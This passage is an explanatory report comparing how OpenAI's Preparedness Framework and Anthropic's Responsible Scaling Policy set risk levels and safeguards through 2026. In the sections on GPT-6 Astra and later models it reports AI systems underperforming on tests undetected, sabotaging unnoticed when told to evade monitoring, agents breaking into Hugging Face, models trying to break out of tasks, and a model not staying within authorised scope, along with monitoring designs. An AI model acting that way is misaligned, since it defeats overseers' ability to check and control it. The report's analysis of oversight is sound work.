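| Model B | 40% | 30 points | 15 points |
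| Model C | 55% | 45 points | 15 points |

Models B and C are High when measured against 2021 tools. None of the three models is High if the baseline moves up with every release, even though novices using model C succeed more than five times as often as novices did in 2021. A fixed baseline therefore makes High easier to reach with each generation, and a developer cannot stay below High by improving its models in small steps.

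It also makes the label permanent. Once model B is High, every later model that helps novices at least as much is also High. This leads to designation inflation even if every label is correct.

Fixed baselines are also awkward to test against. Testers can't recreate 2021 conditions exactly, so they have to approximate them, perhaps by barring participants from using AI tools. Researchers who joined OpenAI after 2024 have no 2024 baseline at the company.

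OpenAI measures a model's level in biology against the tools available in 2021, but it takes newer tools into account when it judges safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rival models that have crossed the same thresholds. Two equally capable models could therefore both be High and still need different safeguards, depending on what competitors had released in the meantime.

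### Five criteria for a graded risk area

Since 2025 OpenAI has graded models only in risk areas that meet five criteria, which it drew up partly with Meta's framework in mind. The risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, by OpenAI's definition of severe harm;
- net new, meaning that the same actor could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI;
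- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

The severity threshold has changed little. In 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk by the same amount of economic damage or severe harm to "many individuals", and it has now replaced "many" with "thousands".

OpenAI can place a risk that does not meet the criteria in a research category, where it studies the risk and develops tests but sets no levels. It began with five research categories, two of which came from dividing model autonomy into three parts. OpenAI kept risk levels for self-improvement because it considered that risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources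 and resist shutdown) became research categories. OpenAI wrote that its threat models for these two were not yet mature enough.

This may be a fair account of the science, but it had a large effect on the rules. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild was Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further without mitigations. The 2025 framework lists making replication a tracked category as a "potential response". OpenAI would then still have to write the thresholds, possibly when it already had such a model.

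Nuclear and radiological weapons became a research category for a different reason. OpenAI pointed to physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, and to the secrecy of the relevant knowledge, which means nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about building weapons. The secrecy makes the risk hard to measure but does not make it small. The risk level that outside readers see used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and now covers only chemical and biological ones.

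### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework rather than making it a research category. GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 had been rated Medium for persuasion, and the revised framework has no equivalent rating.

GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 had all been rated Medium overall. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion but kept all four levels, GPT-4o would have fallen to Low, while o1 and GPT-4.5 would have stayed at Medium because of their ratings for weapons. But OpenAI also removed Low and Medium, so all three are simply below High.

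OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. In the framework, it added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but it did not say which one persuasion fails. Measurability is an unlikely reason, since OpenAI had published persuasion tests for GPT-4o. More likely, the harm is too gradual, or a manipulated election does not count as severe when severity is measured in deaths and economic damage.

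OpenAI's own 2023 framework contains the case against removing persuasion. It defined catastrophic harm in nearly the same way as the version that dropped the category. In it, OpenAI warned that a High model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes" and that a Critical one would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, so the category covered more than politics. The sample scorecard includes tests of whether a model could talk employees into running code with a hidden backdoor or into copying its weights to a new location.

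Rules against political campaigning do not cover those cases. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, and deception under another research category, "Undermining Safeguards", but neither has a threshold. Any intervention would also come later than before, because a High score for persuasion would once have delayed a release, whereas investigations into misuse begin when people are already using the model.

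Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thinks OpenAI was right to remove persuasion. He worries somewhat about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing people's views, which he thinks was OpenAI's focus. The distinction is useful because political persuasion fits poorly in a framework about mass casualties, while a model that can trick staff into releasing its weights could defeat the safeguards in every other area.

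### Vague thresholds and a vague standard

Stein-Perlman finds the 2025 framework better organised than the 2023 version and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, a subject the earlier version covered in one sentence. His main criticism is that much of it is vague. He notes, for example, that OpenAI does not make clear whether a model rated High in biology must enable all novices with basic training to create a threat or only 0.01 per cent of them, which would be 100 in a million.

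He makes a similar complaint about safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This condition would be right for a model of any capability, so it doesn't specify what OpenAI has to do at High or how sure it has to be. The framework also uses the same phrase for Critical. OpenAI does undertake to choose, for each release, how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be, but the framework contains no figures.

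The safeguards required at High also depend on the risk area. For biology, OpenAI requires security controls and, before outside release, protection against misuse. For cybersecurity, it requires these and also protection against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

Stein-Perlman is also concerned that models could greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate any attacks, and so remain below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's wording leaves some room to count such models as High, because it refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automation, which implies there are other ways. In 2023, however, such models had their own level, Medium, which covered any model that made attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. Such a model now falls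 in the same unnamed level below High as one that can only translate or summarise text for attackers.

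## How OpenAI's two levels filled in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI reduced its framework to two risk levels, High and Critical, in April 2025, none of its models was at either level. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, High in biology and chemistry. In September 2026 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model.

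The table lists the labels for nine releases. Press reports and OpenAI's announcements often mention only the new label, so a dash marks a level they leave out.

| Release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High, as a precaution | Below High | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | High, as a precaution | Below High | – |
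| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | – | Below High | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | – | High, as a precaution | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | – | High | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July 2026) | "Treated" as High | "Treated" as High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | Critical | – |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November 2026) | – | Critical | – |

The ChatGPT agent rating comes from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, the Astra rating from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and the GPT-6 Cyber rating from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The 2025 cybersecurity entries follow from OpenAI's statement in *Path to Astra* that in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

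OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 the High label in biology as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that either model could give a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, the threshold for High. A year later, it still treated its newest models as High, as one would expect with a baseline fixed in 2021.

In cybersecurity, all the models in the table released up to November 2025 were below High, all those from February to July 2026 were High, and all those from September on were Critical.

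### From 27 to 76 per cent in three months

OpenAI expected its models to reach the High label in cybersecurity. One of its tests is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were both below High, so the label stayed the same even though the score on capture-the-flag exercises almost tripled from one to the other. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would at least have had to decide whether the newer model had moved from Low to Medium. The rise may overstate the general trend, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialised coding model and GPT-5 is not. These exercises also have a known solution, and usually nobody is defending the system.

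In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason was the models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He said these attacks would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. If he is right, that ability was of limited use against the "reasonably hardened targets" that OpenAI's threshold mentions. But a model could reach the threshold in other ways, such as by finding and exploiting flaws automatically.

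The December decision makes sense as a rule for preparation, since safeguards take months to build and the framework already called for starting on them early. But it also changed the starting assumption. OpenAI would now prepare for High each time and look for evidence that it could relax, instead of treating a model as below High unless the evidence pointed the other way.

Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In March, it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). These safeguards built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex.

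### One label for Sol, Terra and Luna

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest to run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three the same risk levels. OpenAI nevertheless adapted the safeguards "to each model's capability profile", so it evidently saw differences between the models that mattered for safety but that the levels don't show.

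At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. When the three models were released more widely in July, they still had the levels OpenAI had given them in the preview's system card.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which leaves open whether they had crossed the threshold. For self-improvement, it wrote that none of them "reach" High. A month later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated earlier models, including Sol, and "assessed" them at High. It mentioned no new evidence about Sol, but anyone who read only the later post would take the High label for a finding.

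### Astra reaches Critical

The August post was about Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had tested it over the previous few days and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company published this conclusion the next day.

In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

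On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. It cited three kinds of evidence:

- On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and produced far less text to do so. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
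- Experts tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, which let it run commands on the computer behind the browser and gain full control of the operating system.

The first result is weak evidence about Critical, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert assessments come closest to what the threshold describes, but they also show how much judgment went into the decision. The zero-day criterion refers to "many" critical systems, while the post describes attacks on one browser and one operating system. The post also doesn't specify which of the two Critical criteria Astra met, or how much the experts helped. OpenAI drew its conclusion from all the evidence "together", as the framework allows.

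The Critical label is better supported than the earlier High labels. OpenAI left doubt as the basis for High in biology, but for Critical it spent 25 days replacing "cannot rule out" with a positive finding, which gave outside readers new information.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and the company promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The 2025 framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Nine months before Astra's release, Axios had described Critical less precisely, as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. That is a natural way to understand the word, and a reader who did so would have been surprised by the release.

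### Did OpenAI have to halt?

Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating in cybersecurity meant that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. For the High standard, the framework referred to an appendix with examples of suitable safeguards, but it had no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

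The table shows what OpenAI specified as Astra approached the threshold, and what it stopped.

| Date in 2026 | Safeguards specified | Work on hold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | An outline: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of everything Astra does as an agent | Internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls |
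| 18 August | Requirements for isolating software and networks, constant security testing, and deadlines for responding to alerts | The largest planned training run and many smaller jobs |
| 28 August | New requirements now in place for the largest run | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | The two dangers that safeguards must cover, with test results | Some smaller experimental runs |

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. OpenAI wrote in its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while much other work remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and that the framework required this. The framework actually required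 a halt for a Critical model.

If the clause took effect only when a developer formally designated a model Critical, it would have little force, because the developer could always finish its safeguards before making the designation. On that reading, OpenAI could reply that Astra was not yet a Critical model in August. OpenAI had described its safeguards by the time it made the designation on 1 September, so it would have had nothing to halt. It announced the designation and its satisfaction with the safeguards in the same post.

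On another reading, the clause applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule Critical out. This is closer to how the company handles High, where it applies the level's safeguards to a model if it cannot rule that level out. It also fits better with the framework's instruction to treat models "forecasted to reach Critical" with extreme caution. On this reading, whether OpenAI followed the clause depends on whether it had specified a Critical standard by 7 August. The controls it published that day were little more than headings, and it was still working out the detailed requirements in the following weeks. Some work on Astra therefore probably continued before the standard was complete.

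The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so a fuller internal version may have existed earlier. OpenAI must specify the safeguards before development resumes, but they don't have to be in operation by then. On the public evidence, OpenAI partly followed the clause's purpose. It held back its largest run until 28 August and stopped work that fell outside its new controls, at what it called "great cost", but it did not "halt further development" in the sense a reader would expect.

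OpenAI did not update the framework in time either, though it had expected to. This was a forecast rather than a promise, so OpenAI broke no commitment. But it then set the requirements for Critical within a few weeks, with a model almost ready for release, which gave it an interest in requirements that Astra could meet. The timing also had some benefit, because OpenAI had just learned from the Hugging Face incident which of its existing controls could fail.

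### What Critical added to High

Many of the August measures were a response to that incident and would have come without any change of level. One was a new monitoring system, which OpenAI requires whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results). Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

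OpenAI extended this system because of the possible Critical rating. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by its own staff. It also required the strictest security for any work involving Astra, though it applied the same security to other cyber-related work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra-based models had to pass new alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents.

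High and Critical therefore required different safeguards from each other, unlike OpenAI's old Low and Medium levels. Part of that difference had disappeared by November. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was by then monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses with tools.

To release Astra, OpenAI also had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered both the danger of people using Astra for attacks and the danger of Astra attacking something on its own initiative. In its published results, OpenAI compared Astra with Sol.

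| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

Astra did much better than Sol on both tests, but that doesn't show that the remaining risk is small enough. The model itself refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests, and OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch the rest. OpenAI gave no targets in its September post, so readers have no pass mark to compare that figure with. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the framework's safeguards, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, applies here too.

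Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings. It also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though OpenAI had made monitoring one of its main safeguards.

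### GPT-6 Cyber shares Astra's label

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, a version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. OpenAI had rated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High.

The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber includes more real-world results than OpenAI gave for Astra in September. Researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also used it to help build working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a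 remote target, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The change from High to Critical matches this improvement. But GPT-6 Cyber also outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including ones Astra attempted without refusing, so it is more capable of attacks as well as less likely to refuse them. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so the label cannot show this difference or any further increase in later models.

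### Access programmes for vetted users

OpenAI separates Astra from GPT-6 Cyber by deciding who may use each. It built up this system while its models were at High. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI announced that it was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of verified teams. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests. By June 2026, vetted companies and researchers had GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI was making it more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

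The current programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced authorised work. Together with the rules for ordinary accounts, these tiers create four kinds of access.

| User | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra, refusing a wider range of cyber requests than usual |
| Ordinary customer | Astra, with refusals and filters for dangerous cyber requests |
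| Approved defender in Daybreak Blue | Astra for advanced defensive work, once a small group of testers has tried it |
| Selected customer in Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber, for work such as building exploits or attacking a system with its owner's permission |

All the users in the table have a model that OpenAI rates Critical, but what they can do with it differs greatly. The access programmes are consistent with the framework, which lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards against malicious users. But they mean a customer who wants to know what Astra will do has to look at the access tier, because the risk level describes what the model could do without safeguards.

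Restricting access has some clear advantages over adding more levels. The harm from a hacking tool depends heavily on who has it, but a model's level is the same for every user. OpenAI can also withdraw access from one user or widen it in steps. On the day it introduced GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Red customers, and it planned to do the same with the new model over the following weeks.

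However, vetting users does not prevent weight theft or stop a model from acting against instructions. No malicious user was behind the Hugging Face incident. Access tiers are also harder for outsiders to assess than capability levels. A capability threshold has a published definition, even if a vague one, so other developers can compare their models with it. An access tier mainly reflects OpenAI's confidence in particular customers, and a rival's trusted customers may have passed quite different checks.

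OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned ordinary users that its monitoring might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly when an agent runs for a long time.

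### The framework awaits a new version

OpenAI confirmed on 18 August 2026 that it would change the framework. It wanted "a broader approach" that builds on and extends beyond the current document, and it promised to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It did not say whether it would keep the High and Critical levels or when it would publish the new version.

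OpenAI made the change partly because it had failed to predict what a model could do. The new monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, as Constantin reported. In any framework that matches safeguards to levels, a model runs without the safeguards it needs if the developer assigns too low a level or tests too late. Applying some safeguards to every advanced model avoids this, but it also means that fewer decisions depend on the levels.

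The team responsible for the tests may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

As of 4 December 2026, the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appeared to be the latest OpenAI had published. In a May 2026 document on legal compliance, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that document covers how models should behave and sets no risk levels.

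OpenAI's practice has meanwhile advanced beyond its published framework. On 18 November it described three stages that a model now goes through: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A model's alignment matters more as more people gain access to it.

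These reviews can stop a model for reasons unrelated to its level. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The High and Critical levels are based on what a model can do, so a more obedient model with the same abilities would have received the same level.

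## Anthropic splits its thresholds in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, used a single AI Safety Level (ASL) to describe both what a model could do and how the company had to protect it. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024. In March 2025 it added a second threshold for weapons and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protection than it had used for any earlier model, after concluding that the model did not need the next level of protection.

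### One level for the model and its safeguards

Anthropic based its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous biological material. The 2023 policy described three of Anthropic's levels.

| Level | What the model can do | How Anthropic protects the weights | What Anthropic does before and during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | Nothing required | Nothing required |
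| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat | Intensive testing by outside experts, automated detection of misuse |

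In a footnote, Anthropic explained that "ASL-N" mainly meant a set of safety measures, but that it was convenient to call a model "ASL-3" if it needed the ASL-3 measures. It classified Claude 2, its leading model at the time, as ASL-2.

Either of two unrelated abilities could put a model at ASL-3: giving substantial help with catastrophic misuse, or an early ability to replicate without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. A model that could copy itself to new servers but knew little biology would have needed every ASL-3 measure, including those against weapons misuse. Outside readers could not have told from the label which danger a model posed.

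Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define the tests for it before first training an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know where the next level began.

### Thresholds separate from safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024. From then on, ASL referred only to safeguards. Capability thresholds determined when Anthropic had to strengthen them, and each had its own list of required safeguards. Anthropic also divided each ASL standard into a deployment part to guard against misuse and a security part to guard against theft of the model weights, and a threshold could require one part without the other.

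The new version had two thresholds:

- **Weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. This required both parts of ASL-3.
- **AI research.** The model can either do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely, or dramatically speed up AI progress. This required at least the security part of ASL-3, and Anthropic expected to need more.

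For weapons, Anthropic compares what an attacker with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model and using "2023-level online resources". This baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

Anthropic replaced its self-replication threshold with a checkpoint after concluding that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it leads to more testing but does not automatically raise the safeguards. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks either, and committed only to keep studying them.

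Under the 2023 policy, a model moved up a level when it passed tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0 instead requires Anthropic to make a positive case that a model is far enough below a threshold. If it can't, it must "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. Precautionary designation is therefore a rule of the policy, and Anthropic warned that it might apply the rule for "a substantial period" to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

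Two commenters on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disagreed about the revision. One judged the AI research threshold "much higher" than the autonomy threshold it replaced and the safeguards vaguer. The other replied that the new security standard was more specific where it mattered most, because it listed which attackers Anthropic had to defend against. Both are right about the text. The 2023 policy named more individual measures, while version 2.0 mostly stated what the measures had to achieve.

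### Two thresholds become four

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. According to the change log, it added a capability threshold for weapons and split the existing threshold for AI research.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
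| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that has expert teams | Expected to be ASL-4 deployment and security, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
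| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case as well |

The numbers are easy to misread. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3, but so does AI R&D-4, and only the security part. There is no AI R&D-3.

Anthropic defines CBRN-4 more concretely in an appendix, as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This leaves a gap between CBRN-4 and CBRN-3, which concerns people with basic training. A model might greatly help a lone microbiologist but do little for a novice, who would still fail at the practical steps. It would not clearly meet CBRN-3 and would fall well short of CBRN-4.

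AI R&D-5 is the only one of the four thresholds with a number. Anthropic measures progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimates that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms multiplied this by 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run multiplied it by another 3, for a total of about 35-fold a year. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observes or projects two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

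This is a higher bar than "twice as fast" suggests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, discussing the same definition in version 2.0, points out that AI can speed up research without speeding up the supply of chips. If computing power still grows 4.2-fold in a year, the other two factors together have to grow about 290-fold instead of their usual 8.4-fold, which is 2.7 years of their normal progress in one. The post adds that researchers can't observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from noisy benchmarks.

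Splitting the AI research threshold also lowered a security requirement. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected both halves of the threshold to need security against state attackers, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". After the split, only AI R&D-5 requires it. A model that could replace a junior researcher now needs ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment. The change makes sense if such a model is dangerous mainly because of what it might do inside the company, but it goes beyond the clarification Anthropic described in its summary of the update.

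In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. It explained in the change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. By then it had written a weapons threshold that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not written the safeguards themselves. It promised only to describe them before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

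### Claude Opus 4 falls between the weapons thresholds

For any model that might need ASL-3, the policy required Anthropic to decide whether it could show that the model was safely below the ASL-3 threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply ASL-3 and then confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. When version 2.0 came out, Anthropic had nothing to test against for that confirmation because it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds. Anthropic added one for weapons, CBRN-4, shortly before having to use it.

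Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the findings for both models and for their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

| Model | CBRN-3 | ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Far enough below | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Improved, but not close | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not ruled out | Not required |

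Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, including acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it was also better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

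Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having found that the model had reached CBRN-3. It was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3, and reserved the right to return it to ASL-2. After Sonnet 3.7, and before it had results for Opus 4, Anthropic had decided to use the new protections on its next most advanced model whether or not that model turned out to need them, partly to get practice in running them.

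The two findings on Opus 4 therefore differ in strength. "Not ruled out" is compatible with a model just above CBRN-3 or somewhat below it, while "not required" is a conclusion that the model is below the ASL-4 thresholds. Opus 4's ASL-3 protection thus indicated an upper limit on its capabilities more clearly than a lower one.

The label did change how Anthropic treated Opus 4. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time, to block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. It paid researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It also introduced more than 100 new security controls, some of which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Copying a large model would therefore take a thief a long time, giving Anthropic longer to notice.

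### ASL-3 security changes eight days earlier

Anthropic had amended the security part of ASL-3 just before first using ASL-3. The change concerns theft by Anthropic's own staff and is in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May.

| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders Anthropic must guard against | Most insiders | Insiders with no access to systems that process model weights |
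| Insiders outside the standard | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All state-compromised insiders, and anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access |

A state-compromised insider is an employee who works for a foreign government or acts under pressure from one. Version 2.2 calls the other excluded group "sophisticated" insiders, but defines them by their access, not their skill. An engineer with no experience of espionage qualifies if she can request a few hours of access to the right system.

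Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. He doubted that the change was small, because outsiders do not know how many employees could get such access. Version 2.2 gives no number and does not explain what counts as a system that "processes" weights.

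Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and explained in the change log that the dangers behind ASL-3 do not depend much on insiders. The weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic considers more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The AI research scenarios mostly involve a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

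The argument about weapons is about likelihood and may be correct, but a single employee who stole and published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic writes that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use that is central to its threat model. If theft hardly matters for AI research, as the other argument holds, it is unclear why security against theft is one of the two things that AI R&D-4 requires.

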